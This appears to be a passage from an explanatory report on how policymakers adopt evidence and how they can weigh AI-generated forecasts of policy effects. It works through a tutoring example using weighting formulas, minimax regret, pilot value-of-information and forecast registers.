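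Mayors who learned a study's result gave it about a third of the weight in their updated estimate and gave their earlier estimate the other two thirds. They gave more weight to the two large studies (0.46) than to the two small ones (0.33). The large studies had roughly 24 times as many participants on average, so if sampling error were the only reason for doubt, their weight should have risen to about 0.9. But none of the studies took place in Brazil, and a bigger sample doesn't show that a result from Michigan will hold there, so some of the mayors' caution was sensible.

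Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials responded more to good news than to bad news. That conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's result, and neither study is precise enough to settle the question.

In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk on trials of reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a municipality was sending them by 10 percentage points, which is a gain of about 4 points across everyone invited.

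This is the best evidence here that an estimate of impact can change what a government does. However, the policy was cheap and simple, and the talk also reminded mayors that the letters existed. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation might have worked just as well.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that tests small changes to letters and emails. The cities adopted only 27% of the changes, even though they had helped design the trials, the changes cost little, and the results came from their own residents.

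Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of the rest. With so few trials, the true gap could be as large as 25 points, so DellaVigna and colleagues cannot rule out that evidence mattered. Whether the city already sent the letter or email mattered far more. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing letters and emails, but only 12% of the new ones. That 55-point gap was much larger than the 11 points researchers and practitioners had expected.

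The likely reason is inertia. A city that already sends a monthly bill reminder only has to replace the text, but a new message continues after its trial only if someone decides to keep sending it, and usually nobody did. Of the 15 staff who said they remembered their trial's result, 14 recalled it correctly, so forgetting was not the main problem. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help, they rated priority from decision-makers above money, staff and training, and rated stronger evidence and reminders last. The outcomes the cities were targeting improved by an average of about 0.9 percentage points, and would have improved by 2.7 if the cities had adopted every change that worked.

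Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on an estimate. Cities that still employed the staff member who had worked on the trial adopted 33% of the changes, compared with 19% in other cities, though that difference could be due to chance. *How Do Organizations Learn?* (Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma) reports a field experiment at the World Bank in which research findings spread further among colleagues when senior staff received them first. A city that commissions a forecast could therefore decide in advance which manager will act on it and which letter, budget line or contract will change.

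Mistrust of the source may also be an obstacle, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Dutch civil servants who discounted an algorithm's scores had just lived through a scandal over another algorithm. The Brazilian mayors heard about the trials from their own national association, and Hjort and colleagues note that the mayors might have reacted differently to a think tank or a newspaper.

### Better decisions or better justifications?

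Officials may also seek evidence only when they expect to like the answer. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* reports that financial incentives did not significantly increase participation in college savings accounts. The researchers then showed this result to policymakers who run such schemes. The policymakers became less optimistic about the incentives and, according to the paper's abstract, also wanted fewer experiments. However, a summary from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports more interest in funding new evaluations, so it is unclear how much disappointing results discourage officials from seeking further evidence.

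Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, thinks AI could make selective use easier. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, he argues that officials' incentives shape decisions more than a shortage of analysis does. If those incentives stay the same, cheap AI analysis may produce "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions". His main example is the public comments that US agencies must consider before making a rule. A detailed comment used to cost money, so sending one was a sign that the sender had something at stake. Once AI can write one for almost nothing, agencies may start to discount them all, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write.

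Forecasts could lose value in a similar way. Suppose a training programme has no effect, and a language model's forecasts vary with the wording of the question, averaging zero with a standard deviation of $1,000. An official who words the question ten different ways and files only the highest answer will, on average, file a forecast gain of about $1,500. Officials could hardly have requested ten forecasts when each took an economist a month. Requiring them to file every run would make this selection much harder to hide.

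The evidence from the American cities supports Broughel's view that a lack of analysis is often not the problem. The Brazilian mayors and a government survey that Broughel himself cites are counterexamples. In the survey, nearly all of 52 US programme offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their rules. Nick Caputo, whose essay Broughel was answering, replies that Congress, courts and the public could also use AI, to check the reasons an agency gives.

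Gilbert (2026) begins *How AI can transform policymaking* by describing how badly governments can make decisions without AI tools. She recalls policies invented overnight in Downing Street by "four blokes from the same school" and announced in the morning. Her most expensive example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, which paid private companies partly based on whether offenders reoffended. The government forecast £10.4 billion in benefits, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

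AI tools could plausibly help with the overnight policies, where nobody has looked at the evidence. The probation reform is a weaker argument for them, because probation staff had objected before it began and the ministry still went ahead without a pilot. It might have done the same if a model had produced those objections.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, built one such tool, Policy Atlas, to find and summarise research from around the world, and has run early trials with 40 users at the UK health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office. Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, report that users valued how quickly it found evidence and showed what other countries had tried. One research officer said it had saved a great deal of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. The tool's makers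 selected these comments, which don't show that any decision improved.

Nesta also wants central teams to use the tool to question other departments' proposals, and the Treasury to use it to test those departments' spending plans. That would partly answer Broughel, because Treasury officials have good reason to look for weak assumptions in another department's forecast.

Like the other recent work on officials and AI, Policy Atlas summarises research and does not forecast. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given policymakers AI forecasts of a policy's effects and measured how they responded. *GenAI*, a choice experiment with Italian policymakers, asks how far they want AI involved in summarising evidence. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a registered trial with about 60 Sri Lankan officials, half of whom are due to have access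 to an AI research tool until September 2027. The researchers will survey the officials' attitudes to evidence and check how much research appears in their policy documents. With 30 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.73 SD, so it could easily miss a moderate improvement.

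## How much weight to give a forecast: a worked decision

In this invented example, a school district is considering a tutoring programme that costs $300 per pupil. Its officials value each 0.01 SD gain in a pupil's test scores at $50, so the programme is worth its cost if it raises average scores by more than 0.06 SD. Past studies of similar programmes suggest a gain of 0.05 SD. A language model, given a full description of the programme, forecasts a gain of 0.10 SD, with an 80% interval from −0.02 to 0.22. The district would reject the programme if it relied only on the studies and adopt it if it relied only on the forecast.

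The official in charge must first decide how sure she is of the 0.05. Suppose there are ten studies, and the true effects in the places they covered have an SD of 0.10. Together, the studies estimate the average effect across places to within about 0.03, but the effect in any one place typically differs from that average by about 0.10, so her forecast for her own district will typically be off by about 0.10. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) suggest thinking about an average effect by first considering how effects are distributed. If a quarter of pupils would attend regularly and gain 0.20 SD, while the rest would hardly attend and gain nothing, the average would be 0.05 SD, so the forecast is believable.

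### Combining the studies with the forecast

Forecasts from recent models were slightly too spread out in Vivalt's test, so the official multiplies 0.10 by the slope of 0.86 and gets 0.086. The model's interval extends 0.12 on either side of its forecast, which for an 80% interval implies a typical error of 0.12 ÷ 1.28 = 0.094. The forecast's weight comes from the same formula as when an official combines a forecast with her own estimate, with the past studies in place of that estimate:

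weight = 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.094²) = 53%.

The combined estimate is 0.47 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.086 = 0.069. Since this is above 0.06, the district should adopt the programme if it wants the highest expected benefit. However, the margin of 0.009 is small compared with the estimate's typical error of 0.068, so the chance that the programme pays for itself is only about 55%.

A forecast below 0.08 would have reversed the decision. When Vivalt sent GPT-6 Astra the same requests twice, the two sets of forecasts differed by 0.011 SD on average. The official should average several runs when a decision is this close.

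### A programme unlike those in the test

Suppose that older pupils would do the tutoring, and that Vivalt's test included no such programs, although the past studies did. The model's record is then a weaker guide to how far off its forecast might be. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's transfer error by how well it performs on data from a new domain. The official can allow for transfer error by adding a second source of error to the forecast. If she puts it at 0.20 SD, the forecast's typical error becomes √(0.094² + 0.20²) = 0.22. The forecast's weight falls to 17% and the combined estimate to 0.056, so the district should not adopt.

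The table shows how the answer depends on the error she assigns to the forecast. A trial that splits n pupils into two equal groups has a standard error of about 2 ÷ √n SD, so she can also express each error as the size of a trial with the same standard error.

| Basis for the forecast's error | Typical error | Equally precise trial | Weight on forecast | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
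| The model's own interval | 0.094 | 460 pupils | 53% | 0.069 |
| The same, after removing an assumed 0.05 of noise in the trial being forecast | 0.079 | 640 pupils | 61% | 0.072 |
| GPT-6 Astra's typical error in Vivalt's test | 0.12 | 280 pupils | 41% | 0.065 |
| The model's own interval plus a transfer error of 0.20 | 0.22 | 80 pupils | 17% | 0.056 |

The past studies have a typical error of 0.10, which makes them as informative as a trial with 400 pupils. Combining them with the forecast gives the same answer as pooling that 400-pupil trial with the trial in the table.

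*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) develops a related measure called equivalent sample size. This is the number of real observations an ordinary machine-learning model must be trained on to predict as accurately as the language model. In a US household survey, a language model's equivalent sample size was about 600 for predicting whether people owned their home but only about 20 for predicting their hourly wages. The number also depends on the prompt and on the machine-learning model used for comparison. The paper extends the measure to treatment effects, but the survey figures are for predicting people's circumstances, not the effect of any policy.

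The official invented her transfer error of 0.20, and any value above 0.13 would have led her to reject the programme. She has some grounds for a large value, since GPT-6 Astra's typical error on the paper it predicted worst was about 0.3 SD even within the test. A better method is to score a model on several kinds of policy and see how much its errors vary between them. In the simplest version, if a model has been scored on nine kinds of policy and a tenth is drawn in the same way, its error on the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the largest. Andrews and colleagues' intervals for transfer errors also require the new domain to come from the same distribution as the old ones. That assumption is doubtful when officials ask for a forecast because a policy is unusual.

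Andrews and colleagues applied their method to predictions of how much people would pay for gambles. Black-box algorithms predicted better than economic models when both were fitted and tested in the same domain, but the economic models did better in new domains. This is a reason to also ask for an estimate from a simple economic model when a policy is unfamiliar. But the review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cautions that researchers still need to establish how broadly the result applies.

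### Studies the model has already read

The weighting formula also wrongly treats the past studies and the forecast as independent, because the model's training data probably include the studies. If the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate hardly changes, because the two errors are about the same size, but its typical error rises from 0.068 to 0.084. If the official ignored this correlation, she would be too confident in the combined estimate.

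A bias shared by both estimates does more damage. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and Bowen found that behavioural scientists overestimate both how well interventions work and how often published results replicate. A model trained on what researchers write may overestimate effects too. Comparing the two estimates would not reveal this bias, because it raises both. If each is just 0.01 SD too high, the combined estimate should be 0.059, and the district should reject the programme.

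Shrinking the forecast corrects for the exaggeration that Vivalt could measure, but it may be the wrong correction for a new kind of programme. It also leaves any exaggeration in the past studies uncorrected, so the official could first correct those studies for publication bias, or use only those that registered their plans in advance.

If the model has already made full use of the studies, however, adding them again pulls the estimate too far towards 0.05, which in this example makes it too low. To check this, the official can attach the studies to her request and see whether the forecast changes. If it barely changes, she should also work out the decision from the forecast alone. Shared optimism still seems the greater danger, because it pushes the estimate in the direction the programme's supporters already favour.

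### Deciding without probabilities

Officials who do not trust any of these standard deviations can use the method in Manski's *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), which needs only a lowest and a highest plausible effect.

Manski mentions tutoring as a case where a larger dose should bring both more benefit and more harm, since it takes time from other activities. Suppose the only result the official trusts is from a trial of three hours a week, which raised maths scores by 0.20 SD but did harm worth 0.05 SD through lost lessons in other subjects. Her programme offers one hour, which nobody has tested. If more tutoring never reduces either the maths gain or the harm from lost lessons, one hour brings a benefit between 0 and 0.20 SD and a harm between 0 and 0.05 SD. The net effect then lies between −0.05 and 0.20 SD.

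Regret is the difference between what a decision achieves and what the best decision would have achieved. If every school adopts the programme and the effect is −0.05, the regret is 0.11 SD per pupil, made up of the harm and the cost. If no school adopts it and the effect is 0.20, the regret is 0.14. The minimax-regret rule chooses the share of schools that makes the largest possible regret as small as possible:

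share = 0.14 ÷ (0.11 + 0.14) = 56%.

| Share of schools with tutoring | Regret if the effect is −0.05 | Regret if the effect is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.14 |
| 56% | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| All | 0.11 | 0 |

Maximin, a more familiar cautious rule, ranks options only by their worst possible outcome. Policymakers who used it would reject this programme and any other that might fail to cover its cost.

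If the district chooses the 56% of schools by lottery, it also creates a randomised trial. It can then apply the rule again each year using what it has learned, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. Suppose the first year's results narrow the range to between 0.02 and 0.12. The share becomes 0.06 ÷ (0.04 + 0.06) = 60%. If the whole range rises above 0.06, every school gets the programme. The rule sets each year's share to limit that year's regret, so it doesn't sacrifice present pupils' interests for the benefit of future ones.

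Manski reports that people find this proposal controversial because it treats similar pupils differently. He replies that every pupil has the same chance of being tutored before the draw, though he accepts that they are treated differently after it. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, also makes an exception for policies with large fixed costs, since a district would not build half a computer system.

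A more basic weakness is that the rule depends entirely on the upper and lower limits. Raising the upper limit from 0.20 to 0.30 increases the share from 56% to 69%, even if everybody considers 0.30 very unlikely. The method suits officials who can defend their limits and introduce a policy school by school, but it doesn't help those setting a national interest rate.

### When a pilot is worth its cost

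In the version with older pupils as tutors, the combined estimate is 0.056, with a typical error of 0.091. The district would reject the programme, but a pilot might change that decision. *Value of Information* (2017) describes how to value such a study before running it. The method starts with the expected value of perfect information, which is how much the decision would improve on average if the official could learn the true effect. There is a 48% chance that the programme would pay for itself, and in those cases the effect would exceed the break-even point by 0.071 SD on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.48 × 0.071 = 0.034 SD, or $172 per pupil, which is the most that any pilot could be worth.

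A real pilot gives only an estimate, so it is worth less than perfect information. Suppose a pilot costs $100,000 plus $200 per participant. The table compares three pilot sizes for two districts, one that could offer the programme to 10,000 pupils in the coming years and one that could offer it to 2,000.

| Pupils in the pilot | Cost | Value per future pupil | Net value, 10,000 pupils | Net value, 2,000 pupils |
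|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120,000 | $66 | $540,000 | $12,000 |
| 400 | $180,000 | $113 | $949,000 | $46,000 |
| 1,600 | $420,000 | $150 | $1,078,000 | −$120,000 |

The larger district should choose the largest of these pilots, and the smaller district should choose the middle one. Evaluators usually set a trial's size by how reliably it will detect an effect. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) argues that this approach ignores other uses for the money, so a large, expensive trial may provide knowledge of little value to society.

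These figures assume that the pilot tests what the official is unsure about. If her main doubt is whether the district can find enough tutors for every school, a pilot with 200 tutored pupils won't resolve it, just as Tennessee's class-size trial could not show how California would find its teachers.

The pilot's value also depends on how the district uses the result. After a pilot with 400 pupils, the district should adopt the programme if the measured gain is above about 0.065 SD. Requiring statistical significance at the usual 5% level would raise that threshold to 0.196 SD. This would cut the pilot's value from $113 to $69 per future pupil, because the district would reject many programmes that are probably worthwhile.

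Many funders require a statistically significant pilot result, which affects whom a pilot should recruit. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) studies small trials that must pass a significance test before a larger trial goes ahead. The best sample resembles the whole population when the budget is large, but comes from a single group when the budget is very small. The choice of group depends on the treatment's expected effect on its members, the cost of recruiting them, and how well their results predict the effect on everyone else.

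Suppose the district has $40,000 for recruitment, and a pupil costs $100 to recruit in nearby schools and $400 in remote ones. It can recruit 400 nearby pupils, which gives a standard error of 0.10 SD, or 80 nearby and 80 remote pupils, which gives 0.16 SD. Results from the nearby sample may be misleading about remote schools, but the larger trial after the pilot can show whether the programme works only nearby. A district that would go straight from the pilot to full adoption would not have that check, so it should give more weight to how well the pilot sample represents its other pupils.

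If the district can pilot only one of several programmes, the top of each forecast's interval also matters, because the district can drop a programme that fails. Vivalt found that choosing the top tenth of interventions by their 90th percentile instead of their average forecast would change 21% to 40% of the choices. As with interval widths, the comparison is fair only if the planned trials are the same size.

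After a first trial, the best next experiment may test a different comparison. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) shows how to design a second trial to choose the best policy instead of estimating one effect. Under its approximations, that choice depends only on the effects of small adjustments to the policy. If one hour of tutoring looks about right, the district might learn more by comparing 50 minutes with 70 than by comparing one hour with none again.

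### Making a small pilot more precise

A language model can also improve the pilot itself. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called CALM. Suppose every pupil in the pilot writes a paragraph about maths before the lottery, and the model uses it and the pupil's records to predict an end-of-year score. One boy writes that he has given up on maths. The model predicts 45 for him, while its average prediction for pupils with the same recorded traits is 52. The difference of −7 reflects information in his paragraph that the records did not contain.

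If the lottery puts more pupils like him in the tutored group, tutoring will look less effective than it is. CALM uses the differences to correct for such chance imbalances. A model that predicts 10 points too high for everyone doesn't affect the correction, because subtracting the average prediction removes the error. The method also gives the correction more weight where predictions follow real scores closely, and almost none where they are useless.

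The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual scores among pupils with the same recorded traits. If half of the pupils get tutoring and it adds the same amount to every score, Ruan and colleagues' formulas imply that the variance of the estimated effect falls by a fraction ρ². At a correlation of 0.5, 400 pupils provide as much information as 533 would without the predictions. The pilot's value then rises from $113 to $122 per future pupil, an increase of about $93,000 for the larger district. A model that predicts scores only from last year's grades adds nothing, since an ordinary analysis already uses those grades.

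Ruan and colleagues applied CALM to a trial of mobile apps for depression. CALM gave narrower intervals than the standard methods and found an effect among Hispanic women that they did not. The narrower intervals are encouraging, but the subgroup result could be chance, because nobody knows the true effect in that group. CALM's guarantee against bias also holds only in large samples, and its main version splits the participants into three parts. For a pilot with 100 pupils, van Loon and Kanopka's methods may be safer, because some remain unbiased in samples of any size if the trial meets certain design conditions.

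### Should a forecast count at all?

Vivalt favours using AI forecasts to inform beliefs where no trial exists, and points out that they only need to be better than the human judgement officials would otherwise use. But policies without trials are often hard to test, and her results are least informative about those. No one has compared the models with people on her questions, either. An official can partly address this objection by adding a transfer error, but the forecast may then have little influence.

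A stricter view is that officials should use a model only after it has predicted the measured effects of similar policies. Li and Ji's work supports this view because simulated people can give realistic answers and still respond wrongly to a policy. Chetty and colleagues' method meets the standard for job training. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) addresses the theory behind such checks by treating a model's answers as a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the human outcome. But this rule would leave officials without a forecast for most decisions, and they would probably rely instead on colleagues whose judgement nobody has checked against measured effects either.

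Taillandier and colleagues would go further and use simulations of societies only for exploring ideas, and GovTech treats its simulated citizens similarly. This is too strict as a rule for all forecasts, because giving a forecast no weight amounts to assuming that its error is unlimited. Even with a transfer error of 0.50 SD, the tutoring forecast would keep about 4% of the weight. An official who has seen a forecast may also be influenced by it regardless of the rules, and a ministry that officially ignores forecasts will have no record of that influence.

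Much of this disagreement is about the size of the transfer error. Vivalt's position implies that it is often modest. On the stricter view it is unknown until somebody measures it, and on the exploration-only view it is too large for the forecast to matter. The official has good reason to use the forecast for a programme such as tutoring, where trials of similar policies exist, as long as she makes an explicit allowance for transfer error. If a reform is unlike anything in the tests, that allowance should be so large that the forecast can hardly change her decision.

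### Assumption logs and forecast registers

Ministries need routines that keep these judgements visible. The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* sets out how British officials should check analysis, and the 2025 edition adds guidance on black-box models, including AI. Someone other than the analyst must check every analysis, and new methods need more checking than familiar ones. Analysts who use an AI model should plan how to test it, consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and decide when to review it. The guidance also suggests reporting a model's "health" to the official who commissioned the work, because accuracy can decline as conditions change.

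The most useful requirement for the tutoring decision is the assumptions log. It should record who made each assumption, who approved it, how reliable it is and how much it affects the result. For the original decision to adopt, part of the log could look like this:

| Assumption | Value used | The decision changes if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Gain suggested by past studies | 0.05 SD | below 0.03 SD |
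| The model's forecast | 0.10 SD | below 0.08 SD |
| Slope used to shrink the forecast | 0.86 | below 0.69 |
| Transfer error | none | above 0.13 SD |
| Upward bias shared by both sources | none | above 0.009 SD |

An approver could see at once from this table that she should ask about shared bias before spending time on the slope. The log should also contain the official's own estimate and its typical error, both recorded before she saw the forecast. Once results are known, the ministry can compare the official's accuracy with the model's and adjust how much weight each gets next time.

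Departments should also publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year. They may leave a model out for reasons such as national security, or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. The list gives each model's name and purpose, with links to anything published about it. Outsiders can use the list to find a model, but the model's name and purpose don't show how accurate its forecasts have been.

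A public register of scored forecasts would fill that gap, and researchers already run something close to one. The Social Science Prediction Platform ranks its forecasters on a public leaderboard, and the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages researchers to post their accepted study plans there before they have outcome data. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study accurately tended to do so on others, and that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than average. Past scores are therefore a sound reason to give one forecaster more weight than another. A government register could test whether the same holds for AI models.

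Each entry would need the date, the model version, the full prompt, every run, the interval, the kind of policy and, later, the measured effect. Fifty entries would be enough to detect seriously overconfident intervals. If 80% intervals contained only 60% of 50 independent results, the shortfall would be about 3.5 standard errors. With ten entries, the same shortfall would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

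A register could also replace the official's invented transfer error with a measured one. Suppose forecasts for tutoring by older pupils typically miss by 0.22 SD, while their intervals imply a typical miss of 0.094 SD. The transfer error is then √(0.22² − 0.094²), or about 0.20 SD. The ministry needs measured effects to calculate this, and starting the policy in 56% of schools, chosen by lottery, would provide them. A policy that starts everywhere on the same day rarely does.
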